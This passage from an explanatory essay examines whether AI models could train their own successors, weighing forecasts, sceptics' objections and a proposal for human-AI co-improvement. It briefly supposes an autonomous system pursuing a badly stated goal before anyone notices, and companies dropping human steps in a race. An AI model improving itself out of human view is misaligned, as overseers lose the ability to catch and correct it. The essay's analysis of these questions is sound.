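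But this pattern may partly reflect what researchers chose to look for. Laboratories expected to have more chips every year, so they had little reason to search for methods that work well without them. Conitzer also suggests that the importance of scale could help a model build its successor, because a few key algorithmic improvements might be enough for it to train a model larger and more powerful than itself.

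A laboratory can buy more chips if its models earn more money. According to Todd, Anthropic's revenue grew at an 81-fold annualised rate in the first three months of 2026. He doubts this can last, partly because there isn't enough computing power to serve customers. Local opposition is another obstacle, and led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in those three months. This way of getting chips depends on customers, investors and builders, so a model that relies on it is a partial seed.

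### Forecasts of automated AI research

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the boldest of these forecasts. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, he said in May 2026 that there was at least a 60 per cent chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028. He imagines telling a system to make a better version of itself, which it then "does that completely autonomously". Such a system would nearly be a strict seed, although somebody would still give the order and provide the chips.

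Clark bases his forecast on how quickly the technology has been improving. He doesn't give separate odds for lasting memory or continual learning, so he must expect either that these gaps will close by 2028 or that a model can work around them. A workaround is quite possible for a single successor, because notes and logs can replace some of the missing memory. Clark knows more than outsiders about what Anthropic's models can do, but Axios points out that such warnings also suit a company that presents itself as the responsible one.

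Clark's forecast could come true without any acceleration. A model might build one successor by itself, but the next could be much harder to build. In a pilot study that METR published in August 2025, forecasters estimated the chance that effective compute, which combines chips and software efficiency, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median expert put it at 20 per cent, and the median superforecaster, someone with a record of accurate predictions, at 8 per cent. These estimates are lower than Clark's, but they concern a different event and predate most of the evidence on automated research.

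Many people inside the laboratories make a similar distinction. In his newsletter, Clark reproduces a 2026 statement whose signatories include chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The signatories say the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, but it is hard to predict how much this will accelerate progress. They want the American government to support an international effort to find ways to deliberately pace automated AI development.

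Researchers surveyed about human-level AI give much later dates. In a 2023 survey, 2,778 researchers gave it an even chance of arriving by 2047. A later panel of 205 experts gave a median date of 2050, assuming it arrives this century, and the middle half of their answers fell between 2039 and 2065. A system needs a very wide range of abilities to count as human-level, so someone who thinks memory and continual learning are hard will name a late date, but could still expect AI to automate AI research much sooner.

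The builder argument depends more on the order of these two events than on either date. Greenblatt and the *AI 2027* co-author expect automated research to come first and then help produce human-like continual learning. Patel and Byrnes are less confident that a model can do so much without learning on the job. If their doubts are justified, people would have to invent continual learning first.

### The sceptics

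In Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, calls it "nonsense" to expect an AI to produce a series of ever better AIs on its own. He points out that programs have improved themselves for decades, for example through simulated evolution, but says the hard part is the research needed to create a more powerful successor. In his view, a system can't improve recursively unless it can also improve its own training and hardware and test itself exhaustively in the real world.

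Bentley is right that a strict seed would have to test its successors outside a simulation, and agents are still weak at open-world work. His requirement that it also improve its hardware seems too strong. If the return to research is above 1, better software alone can accelerate progress on the same chips, at least until it reaches a ceiling. Bentley's objection is much stronger if the return is below 1, because a chain of successors would then need growing supplies of chips or labour to keep up its pace.

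In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) accepts that systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine can improve parts of their own machinery. But he thinks such results come nowhere near demonstrating a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence. He compares the problem to creating life in a laboratory. After seventy years, chemists can make many of a cell's components but still can't get them to keep one another going. Reactions that work separately can fail when combined.

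This is a fair warning about experiments in which people set up every loop and choose every test. But chemists have to assemble a cell from scratch, whereas AI laboratories already make successors through a process that involves people. A laboratory can replace those people one task at a time and check whether the process still works.

Klainerman's other argument is more directly about missing capabilities. Training improves a system against a goal that people have set, and he asks what goal could have led an optimiser to discover calculus or quantum mechanics. He expects that, for the foreseeable future, humans will make the improvements that need new ideas or fundamental changes in design. On this view, if continual learning needs such a change, the model won't invent it. But if better notes, retraining and replay are enough, a model could fill the gap even if Klainerman is right about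 new ideas. He wrote this after OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written mathematical papers, so he doesn't think proving hard theorems is good evidence of an ability to create new theories.

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, thinks a kind of recursive self-improvement has been going on for years, since people use each generation of models to write code for the next. In Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), he says that attempts to have models train and improve other models, including work by OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy, have brought minor improvements but no big creative leaps. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, replies in the same article that the companies are now much closer to such leaps, citing the growing share of Anthropic's research that AI does. That share is relevant as a measure of automation, but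 a model can do much of the routine work without making any creative leaps.

There may also be no clear moment that settles the argument. Live Science describes a Chinese proposal that ranks self-improving systems on five levels, from those whose development is largely led by humans to those that improve how they improve themselves. Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at the University of Oxford, sees this progression as a gradual handover, after which nobody may be able to name the last model that humans built.

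### The case for improving together

Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster, two researchers at Meta, think it is a mistake to try to remove people from the process of improving AI. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025), they propose that laboratories build AI specifically to do research with people, from choosing a problem to analysing the results. They expect this to be faster and safer than autonomous self-improvement.

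Weston and Foerster argue that the biggest advances in AI usually combined a new method with new data. AlexNet, the neural network that made deep learning famous in 2012, needed ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled pictures, and reasoning models needed collections of problems with answers that a program can check. People found these combinations only after many wrong turns. Since humans and AI are currently good at different things, Weston and Foerster expect a team of both to find the next combination sooner. They add that models became good at coding because developers worked on it deliberately, and that collaboration would improve in the same way if developers built tests and training data for it.

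The safety argument is that people who take part in every step can notice when the research goes in a bad direction. An autonomous system might pursue a badly stated goal for a long time before anybody noticed. Weston and Foerster also hope that people will understand more as the AI improves, and so keep up with it.

This approach especially suits a model that lacks some abilities. A colleague can tell the model in October why February's experiment failed, and an experienced researcher can tell it to abandon a poor line of work. Such help raises what Burtsev calls closure, because more of the AI's output ends up in the successor. The agents that failed on the two NeurIPS questions might have done much better with an hour of expert help each day, although nobody has tested this.

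Weston and Foerster present no experiment that compares the two approaches, and their claim about speed will probably hold only for a limited time. While the model has large gaps in its abilities, people speed the work up more than they slow it down. As the gaps close, the human steps take up a larger share of the total time and begin to limit the speed-up. Weston and Foerster expect AI to overtake people in a growing number of areas and eventually to be able to improve itself. A company in a race would then have a strong reason to drop the human steps, even if keeping them were safer. Clark writes in his newsletter that "perhaps" the two are "just grasping for a world that is unlikely to exist".
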